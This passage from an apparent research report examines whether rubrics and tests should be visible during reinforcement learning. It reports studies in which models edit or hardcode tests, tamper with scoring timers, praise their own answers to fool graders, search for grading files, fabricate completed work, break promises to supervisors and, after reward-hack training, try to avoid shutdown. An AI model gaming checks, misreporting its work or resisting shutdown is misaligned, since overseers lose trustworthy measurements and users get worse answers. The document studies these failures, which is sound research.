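The two methods also performed about equally well on writing tasks. On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 varied writing requests, the untrained model scored 49.2, the hidden-rubric policy 64.6 and the scaffolded policy 63.7. On a creative writing benchmark, the scores were 27.9, 35.0 and 34.0, in the same order. The scaffolded policy was trained on writing for 250 steps rather than 300, which may account for the difference of about one point.

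Measures other than the two benchmarks' own criteria also suggest that rubric training did much less damage in writing than in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored answers on four general qualities, such as whether they address the main request first and avoid repetition. Hidden-rubric training raised this score by 16.0 points in writing and lowered it by 28.9 in medicine. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. The reason for the difference is still unclear.

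These results give no sign that early exposure to a rubric teaches a policy to write worse. But the ten-aspect example implies that answers will be narrow when the rubric is in the prompt, and none of these scores measures whether they are.

In an experiment without training, Skalnes and colleagues measured how a model's answers change when it can see a rubric. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to answer 105 HealthBench questions. Three other models each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing HealthBench's physician-written rubric. GPT-5.6 Terra then received one of these rubrics and edited its answer to pass every criterion, changing as little as possible. Finally, another model scored the original and edited answers on the physicians' rubric.

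The measure is the net share of missed expert criteria that the edit fixed:

(expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) ÷ (expert criteria missed before)

When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to satisfy rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, the improvement on the expert rubric was zero. Edits to satisfy rubrics by Anthropic's Opus 5 produced a small but statistically significant improvement. In the reverse test, answers edited to satisfy the expert rubric did not reliably score higher on the generated ones. However, edits that made an answer fail one rubric substantially lowered its score on the other.

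The ten-aspect example would predict more improvement than this. If a policy adds the listed aspects to an answer and removes nothing, it should supply 30 percent of the aspects missing under a second rubric, because each has a three in ten chance of being on the first rubric. The low real figure is surprising because the generated rubrics had looked moderately good on older measures, such as the similarity of their criteria to the experts'. Perhaps the two rubrics overlap mostly on points that a strong model already covers. Breaking those points in an answer would then lower both scores, but the additions needed to satisfy one rubric would rarely be the ones missing under the other.

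Satisfying a visible rubric in full brought little or no improvement on the expert rubric. This is a mild form of gaming, since the visible rubric score rose with little or no gain in measured quality. The answers didn't get worse on average, perhaps because the model had to keep most of the original text. A policy writing from scratch would have more freedom to leave things out.

The experiment also has no control in which GPT-5.6 Terra revised its answer without a rubric, so it is unclear whether revising with the rubric works better or worse than simply making a second attempt. The expert rubric includes only the criteria the experts chose, so some edits may have helped in ways they did not list.

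### Gaming when the criteria are always visible

Other studies found gaming in models that could read the criteria, but without comparing them with models that could not. The best-known early example on written work is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which a model revised 23 college application essays and a second copy of the same model judged them. The judge scored each essay and gave written feedback, the writer revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Three people then rated each version of each essay using that rubric.

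With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only in the grammar and punctuation category. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the divergence came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as a judge. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human ratings improved in the later rounds.

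Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw one earlier round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was larger with a longer shared history. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

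This result is sometimes relevant to rubric disclosure but doesn't measure its effect, because the writer could read the rubric in all four conditions and only the history changed. The human raters used the same rubric, so the gap reflects how the judge applied the rubric, not what the rubric left out. The ten-aspect example concerns omissions, which would be a problem even with a perfect judge.

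Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called *School of Reward Hacks* from about a thousand small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each example, the user describes a flawed scoring method and the answer exploits the flaw. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 and several other models exploited scoring methods in new tasks. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated bad behavior, such as giving dangerous advice and trying to avoid shutdown.

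The control data paired the same prompts with ordinary, honest answers, so both groups of models read the scoring methods and differed only in the answers they learned to imitate. The experiment shows that a model can learn a general habit of exploiting disclosed scoring methods from examples of it, but not that disclosure alone produces the habit.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) provides related evidence from outside writing. It gave two AI agents modeling tasks with an assigned metric, and the agents specialized strongly in whichever metric they had. This shows that a stated target strongly influences the work, which is desirable if the target is good. But comparing one stated metric with another doesn't show what the agents would have done without one.

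### Visible criteria as clearer instructions

Someone who favors disclosure could reply that meeting visible criteria isn't suspicious. If a user asks for a dose, the warning signs and when to call a doctor, a good answer includes all three, and a rubric can supply the same information. On this view, a policy that changes its answer after reading the rubric has simply learned what people want, as in the case where it couldn't tell ten valuable aspects from ninety worthless ones.

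Some evidence for this reply comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a model was trying to please its grader or its users. In early trials, the researchers took models they had trained to please one known party and trained them further on invented documents about some party's preferred coding style. The models adopted the style to about the same extent whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used that style.

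A model could reason in the same way about a rubric. If the rubric gives points for mentioning signs of dehydration, the model may infer that parents need to know them. The change in its answer would look the same as if it were only optimizing for points.

To separate the two explanations, Højmark and colleagues had one copy of a model learn that the grader rewarded one behavior and users or developers wanted the opposite, and another copy learn the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the model can't be trying to serve users or developers. The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership preferred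 honesty, and 9 percent when it had learned the opposite. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

For the late version, at least, information about the grader did more than indicate what its developers wanted. But this result comes from a coding task, and the model got its beliefs about the grader from training rather than from criteria in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did recognize the setup as a test and wrote the code in the users' preferred style.

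A similar test for rubrics could present the same list of criteria once as the user's request and once as a grader's checklist. If answers omit unlisted material only when the list appears as a checklist, the model is probably trying to satisfy the grader. If they omit it both times, the model is interpreting instructions too narrowly. Another version could add a criterion that the user plainly doesn't want. Framing may also affect what a policy learns in training, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

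The remedy depends on this distinction. A policy that reads instructions too narrowly might improve if the prompt said that the list was incomplete, but one that optimizes for the grader would also need a change in the reward. In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed the reward by adding a criterion that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the hidden-rubric policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 without lowering its score on the usual ones. Some improvement was likely, because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

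However, the reader misses the same information whatever the policy's reason for writing to the criteria. In the ten-aspect example, a policy that interprets the three criteria as the whole request writes the same narrow answer as one that only optimizes its score.

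## Evidence from coding tasks with visible tests

Coding tasks let researchers study disclosure with grading that requires no judgment. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, so a set of tests works like a rubric with exact criteria. Researchers can hide the tests from an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files), let it read them, or let it edit them, while scoring its code the same way each time.

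### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the task description to catch models cheating. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real open-source software. A language model altered the original tests to create two versions. The one-off version changes a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and the conflicting version adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that the original fix, or no fix at all, could pass. Agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking these rules.

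When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the SWE-bench tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and prevented editing. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

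The near-zero rate with hidden tests is almost guaranteed, because an agent is unlikely to produce a wrong result it has never seen. So the experiment shows that this kind of cheating depends on seeing the tests, but not how much visibility encourages gaming when the tests are correct, as most rubric criteria presumably are.

Some of the altered tests were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Repairing such a file would count as cheating, and only an agent with edit access could do it, so these files may explain part of the difference in cheating between editable and read-only tests.

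How much instructions reduced cheating depended on the model and the tasks. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt asked them to implement the description without modifying the tests. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting agents quit and flag a task for a human reduced GPT-5's rate on these tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

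### METR's two task suites

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described similar behavior in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025). In one kind of exploit, models interfered with the timer used for scoring. OpenAI's o3 gamed its score much more often on RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research tasks, than on HCAST, a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that this difference was partly because agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench but generally not in HCAST.

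However, the two suites differ in other ways. RE-Bench tasks are open-ended, and an agent may have hours to raise a numerical score as much as it can. Many HCAST tasks take a person only minutes, and an agent can finish them honestly and stop. HCAST also covers cybersecurity and general reasoning. Because RE-Bench has so few tasks, one or two that are easy to exploit can strongly affect its average.

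*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied what agents could access within a single set of tasks. Securing the environment, for instance by removing the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88 percent, without lowering task success. In one case, o3 copied answers from a file of precomputed results, but solved the task honestly when the file was removed. Hiding this file did no harm because it contained only answers, whereas the tests in *ImpossibleBench* also contained information about what the task required.

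### Showing agents correct tests

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) put correct tests in the prompt. Five small models wrote code for 148 hard tasks after seeing none, half or all of the tests. In two further conditions, the prompt prohibited them from using the tests to write their code. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which a model's code passed every test, including any the model had not seen.

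| Tests in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder-8B | Ministral-8B | GPT5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Half | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| Half, use forbidden | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |
| All | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All, use forbidden | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |

This setup is close to putting a rubric in the prompt, because the models could read the tests but not change them. Seeing all the tests at least doubled every model's success, and forbidding the models to use them made little difference. When all the tests are visible, though, a higher score could come from either a better understanding of the task or code fitted to the tests.

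The results with half of the tests are more informative, since the code still had to pass the hidden half. Success rose by 12 to 19 points. The visible tests probably helped by clarifying details, such as the expected output format, that the hidden tests also checked. A model could also gain a little by fitting its code to the visible half, but only if the code already passed the hidden half.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, examined what happens to the parts of a task that no test covers. They asked two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programs can reuse. A set of 222 tests checked how the table behaved on a demonstration page. The agents had no access to the tests in six runs. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see the names of those that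 passed or failed, but not the test code.

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, they chose to run the tests in 11 of the 12 runs and passed 221 or 222 each time. But in seven of these runs, the agent had written some of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, leaving the library's version unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused library code, the tests still passed.

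The other four runs produced libraries that the page did use and that passed all 222 tests, so access to the tests brought a real improvement. But these runs also left out things the tests did not check. The Claude agent included a file for publishing the library and wrote its own unit tests in all three of its runs without access, but did neither in any of its six runs with access.

These tests were correct and the agents could not tamper with them, so the results resemble the narrow answers in the ten-aspect example. Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests measured the table's behavior accurately. Under this report's definition, it is reward gaming if the score rises but the requested library doesn't improve.

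A warning in the prompt may have made the Claude agent less likely to bypass the library. When the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, the agent's page used the library in all three runs. Under a looser prompt, its page bypassed parts of the library in two of three runs. The GPT agent bypassed parts of the library under both prompts whenever it ran the tests. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs and the prompts differed in several ways.

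Showing agents more of the tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then scored the results on hidden tests that combined those features. The written specification covered everything in the hidden tests. When agents also saw some tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

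This gap includes ordinary coding failures as well as gaming. Deliberate exploits were rare, and agents more often built features that worked separately but not together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also notes that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any reward hacking.

One of the rare exploits shows how selection can favor gaming. An agent produced a "compiler" that stored the right outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked candidates by visible score, so it kept the fake compiler.

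Reinforcement learning can select for gaming in a similar way. In one training environment in *SimHack* (2026), answers that hardcoded results for the example tests were much rarer than ordinary incorrect programs but came to dominate training. Experiments that only change a prompt, like most of those above, may therefore underestimate how much gaming appears after training.

### When hidden tests leave the task unclear

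Tests often contain requirements that the task description omits, which helps explain why hiding the tests lowers honest success. In one SWE-bench task, a date form crashes when someone submits a very large year. The description requires only that the crash be fixed, but the hidden test also requires the program to return the exact text "0-0-0", so a programmer could fix the crash sensibly and still fail.

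Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common overly strict tests are. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human experts had already screened, and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On tasks with known labels, the models had caught 89 percent of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones.

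The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the rest. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the overly strict tests, then reran 2,186 fixes that had failed, and 61 percent passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29 percent of failed fixes passed, so some of the 61 percent may have been wrong.

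Other audits found similar problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59 percent of them had tests that rejected correct fixes, according to Aggarwal and Hu's summary. *TestJack* (2026) judged that 29 of the 113 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE, had underspecified prompts.

Ambiguous tasks may also encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems. If ambiguity is part of the cause, showing the criteria could reduce some kinds of gaming while making others easier.

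Developers can clarify a task without showing the tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had a model write task descriptions from hidden tests, then revised each description until models from three families accepted it. They also gave agents feedback after a failure. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures when told only that their work had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed.

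### How far the comparison applies to rubrics

A policy with a rubric in its prompt can't change the grader's copy, so rubric gaming has no direct equivalent to editing tests, which made up much of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which required only read access to the tests.

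Researchers disagree about whether reading tests counts as hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not treat it as hacking, while *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) counts any access to held-out tests. A policy does nothing wrong by reading a rubric that its developers put in the prompt, so the issue is what it writes afterward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering with tests from fitting code to visible tests, and only fitting has a clear counterpart in rubrics.

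Even this counterpart is inexact, because code fitted to the test inputs can fail when people run it on other inputs, while a written answer to a single question has no other inputs. A closer parallel is *Building to the Test*, where agents passed the checks but neglected the rest of the request.

SWE-bench gives credit only when every test passes, so an agent can fail the whole task by missing a single unstated detail. Because rubrics give partial credit, hiding one may hurt honest performance less than hiding tests does.

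A grader based on a language model can be persuaded by the explanation that comes with code, whereas a test checks only what the code does. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent made a change that contradicted the task and said that it kept the software compatible with older settings, and the model reviewing the record accepted this justification.

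A policy that can see its rubric might falsely claim to have done work that a criterion asks for. *CoHARL* (2026) describes an early trial in which the reward combined tests with a judge's score. The rate at which the policy fabricated completed work rose from 31 to 78 percent within 10 training steps, though the judge may not have been the only cause of the increase.

Written criteria can also catch problems that tests miss. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from a SWE-bench task that asks for a change to how a program groups database results. One fix passed the official tests but broke existing behavior, and a written criterion caught the problem.

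## What a policy learns about a hidden rubric from its rewards

A policy that never sees the rubric still gets information about it from the rewards. If answers that mention dehydration consistently score higher than other answers to the same question, training makes the policy mention dehydration more often. GRPO reinforces whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common, so the policy can learn to meet a criterion without inferring that it exists.

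Features that merely accompany good answers can spread too. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with GRPO on school math problems and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training helped predict whether the feature would grow stronger or weaker, but not by how much. When a model is trained on medical questions, a stock phrase that tends to appear in thorough answers could spread this way even if no rubric includes it.

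### Criteria that many rubrics share

How quickly a habit spreads depends on how common it already is and how well it pays. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this as a formula for GRPO:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behavior, Ā is the average advantage of those answers, and κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. Δθ is how much one batch of training raises the behavior's log-weight, and a higher log-weight makes the behavior more likely in later answers. Growth slows again once nearly every answer shows the behavior, because the answers in a group then barely differ.

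A fixed rubric applies every criterion to every question, so each batch of rewards adds evidence about the same few criteria. When each question has its own rubric, the amount of evidence about a criterion depends on how many rubrics include it. Suppose 80 percent of the rubrics in a medical training set give a point for telling the reader to see a doctor, and 1 percent give a point for warning against sponging a feverish child. Each rubric totals 12 points. The policy gives 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, and at first it includes each piece of advice in 5 percent of its answers, whatever the question.

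| | See a doctor (80% of rubrics) | Don't sponge the child (1% of rubrics) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the advice earns a point | 16,000 | 200 |
| Groups in one pass where some answers earn the point and others don't | about 9,000 | about 110 |
| Average reward from adding the advice to every answer | 0.067 | 0.0008 |
| Share of answers with the advice, once the common advice reaches 74% | 74% | at most 5.2% |

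The last row follows from the formula if both pieces of advice have the same effect on an answer's advantage wherever they earn a point. The policy also learns to recommend seeing a doctor on the fifth of questions whose rubrics don't reward it, since the advice isn't penalized there. It ends up adding this advice to most answers, whether or not the reader needs it.

The rare criterion is easier to learn if something in the question signals it. If it appears only with questions about feverish children, the warning almost always earns the point on those questions, and 110 groups may be enough for the policy to learn the connection. The policy would then be learning useful medical knowledge rather than gaming the rubric. If the 1 percent of rubrics that contain the criterion have nothing else in common, the policy can't predict when the warning will earn a point, and even a tiny penalty for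 length would outweigh the average gain from including it.

Rubrics for different questions often have much in common because a model writes them all from the same instructions. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to treat completeness as "important". They told it to include a criterion about conciseness only if brevity mattered for the question, and then only as "optional", which carries less than half the weight of "important". A policy that never reads these rubrics can still learn that a fuller answer usually scores higher than a shorter one.

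Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 percent of the total weight. Criteria that require the grader to check whether a claim is true or whether something is absent made up 8.6 percent. After training with a hidden rubric, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to 42.5 percent, and from 51.6 percent of the second kind to 49.6 percent.

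The policy's answers also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. On a seven-point scale, the trained medical policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these patterns are correlations and don't prove that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline. But the policy did change in the direction the rubrics shared.

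### Habits that suit the grader

The same grader scores every question, so its mistakes act like a criterion that appears in every rubric. To track these mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check, every 25 steps, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

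Part of the rise may reflect the order of learning. If the policy learns to actually meet the easier criteria first, errors will make up a larger share of its later gains. However, the policy's HealthBench score also fell late in the medical run with the weak grader, so training did make the answers worse.

The grading errors fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, when it only implied what was required, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. These proportions were nearly the same in both fields, with both graders and throughout training. A policy can benefit from such errors without knowing the particular criterion, because a paragraph on roughly the right subject will often earn credit.

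*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies this process in a more controlled way by planting known biases in the grader. It compares the biases by how easily a policy discovers them and how much it can exploit them. These two properties roughly match the terms π and Ā in the formula for how behaviors spread.

A model can also learn to raise its reward with praise. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, partly to improve its writing and emotional intelligence. In early runs that focused on only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, as one would expect when the same criteria recur. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards and built a filter against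 two habits: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the answer itself, for example as "well-structured and comprehensive".

An answer with either habit now scored zero, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues also designed the reward so that improving on a single criterion brought diminishing returns. They report that the filter made training more stable and allowed longer runs, though they describe this only in words. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original on seven benchmarks. However, the filter checks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, so a policy could learn to put it in the second.

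Self-praise has appeared in other projects too. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work on instruction following in which policies fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Self-praise can even appear when there is no rubric to read or infer. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used each rating as the reward. The 60 training runs produced very different models, including one that wrote "a complete and well-structured draft" and gave itself full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that grades itself is an extreme case.

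### How much of a hidden rubric a policy has absorbed

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a way to estimate how much a policy has learned about rubrics it can't see. For each of 300 test questions, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers. They then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write each answer with and without the rubric. The measure, which they call the self-internalization gap, is the average over all the answers of:

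(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric) ÷ answer length in tokens

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in its prompt. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

With the strong grader, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end of training. With the weak grader, it improved until about the middle of training and then leveled off or got worse, even though the training reward kept rising. Within each run, the gap closely followed the score from the three reference models, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of that score's peak. Developers could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel of stronger graders.

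The policy wasn't trained on the 300 questions, so it can't have learned their individual rubrics from rewards. It must have learned what rubrics in the field tend to require, or how to write better answers. In either case, a gap near zero means that putting the rubric in the prompt would change the policy's answers very little. Both the benefit and the harm of showing a rubric should therefore shrink as a policy learns what good rubrics have in common.

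### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't cover every bad habit that training will produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question whose rubric awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary fact about solubility earns the same 9 points as one that doesn't.

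The OnlineRubrics method adds new criteria during training. At each step, a separate model compares the policy's answers with those from the original model or the policy's previous version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the meaningful ones into criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria for a question. One criterion required that the answer avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which directly targets padding.

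Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that missing criteria can do. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The update that training makes then differs from the ideal update by at most:

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] × total weight of the missing criteria

In this formula, π is the policy, and the first factor measures how much the probabilities of its answers change when its parameters change slightly. Each missing criterion that OnlineRubrics finds lowers the limit. The proof assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, so it covers criteria missing from the rubric but not the grader's errors.

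Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed, human-written rubrics raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, from 30.0 to 46.4 percent. The win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers barely changed, going from 28.2 to 28.0 percent. Much of the apparent gain from the hidden rubrics therefore probably came from longer answers.

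OnlineRubrics raised the ordinary win rate to 55.0 percent and the corrected one to 30.4 percent. Adding the same list of general requirements to every rubric instead produced an ordinary win rate of 44.4 percent and a corrected one of 30.3 percent, so the new criteria made a clearer difference to the ordinary win rate.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. A rubric-writing model reads the search results and several of the policy's answers to the same question, so it has more information than the policy had when writing any one answer. It adds positive criteria for useful findings that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria for undesirable behavior. For instance, a policy can raise its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a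 negative criterion can penalize this.

After each round of answers, the method drops any added criterion on which every answer scores the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. A dropped criterion had no effect on the ranking of that group of answers. But if the policy later returns to a behavior that the criterion penalized, that behavior goes unpenalized until the rubric-writing model adds the criterion again.

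This training raised the model's average score across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of evolving rubrics from that of reinforcement learning in general, and all four benchmarks use rubrics.

Developers can't show criteria like these to a policy in advance, because the criteria come from answers the policy has just written. But they could show it the original rubric and use the new criteria as a hidden check on how it responds. In the ten-aspect example, comparing a narrow answer with a broader one would reveal the missing aspects, and the next reward could take them into account.

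### Models that reason about the grader

A policy can pick up all of these habits without any notion that a grader exists. Capable models do have that notion, however, and some reason about what would earn a high reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. In one of his examples, a reward-seeking model considers hardcoding some test results but decides not to hack because a grader would probably notice. A policy can also hack without seeking reward, as when it praises its own answers only because training reinforced the phrases.

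A model can still guess at a hidden rubric. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader probably checked and tailored their work to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

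Agents can also search for the grading code. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 from a training run without safety training searched for or opened it in up to a third of samples. In one case, a model added unrelated text-processing code to its solution because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

The main evidence that such beliefs affect behavior comes from the contrastive test, which sets the grader's preferences against those of users or developers. Højmark and colleagues first tried the test on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party each time. They then applied it to o3 in 14 coding evaluations, using style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. When the test compared two other parties, the model's preferences changed much less across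 versions. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any document it read.

Training a model to hack rewards also had a large effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to hack rewards, the shift was 86 points. This is consistent with *School of Reward Hacks*, where models trained on examples of cheating later exploited scoring methods in new tasks.

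Reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the contrastive test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and found no increase.

The variety of the training may be one factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, a trick that works in one of a hundred equally common environments helps in only 1 percent of training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it.

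*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis, based on a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

If this prediction also holds for written rubrics, developers face a trade-off. Writing a new rubric for every question makes each criterion harder to learn, but it may also favor a policy that infers the rubric from the question. This is mostly harmless when the rubrics are good, since inferring the rubric is then much the same as inferring what a good answer needs. But if the grader rewards something users don't want, a reward-seeking policy will produce it.

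A visible rubric would also be more useful to a reward-seeking policy than to one that had only learned habits. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, so showing a rubric may be riskier late in a long training run than early on.

### What hiding can and can't prevent

Hiding a rubric can prevent gaming that depends on the details of a single question. A policy can't copy the dose of sodium bicarbonate from a rubric it hasn't read, or stop after covering the three listed aspects if it doesn't know what they are. This protection is strongest on questions the policy hasn't trained on, and it fails if an agent can find the rubric file.

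Hiding a rubric only delays the gaming of criteria that recur, whether in one fixed rubric or across many separate ones. A policy would probably learn the 29 reusable criteria in *Health-SCORE* from its rewards much sooner than thousands of criteria that each apply to one question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that the delay can be short, since quality dropped rapidly early on.

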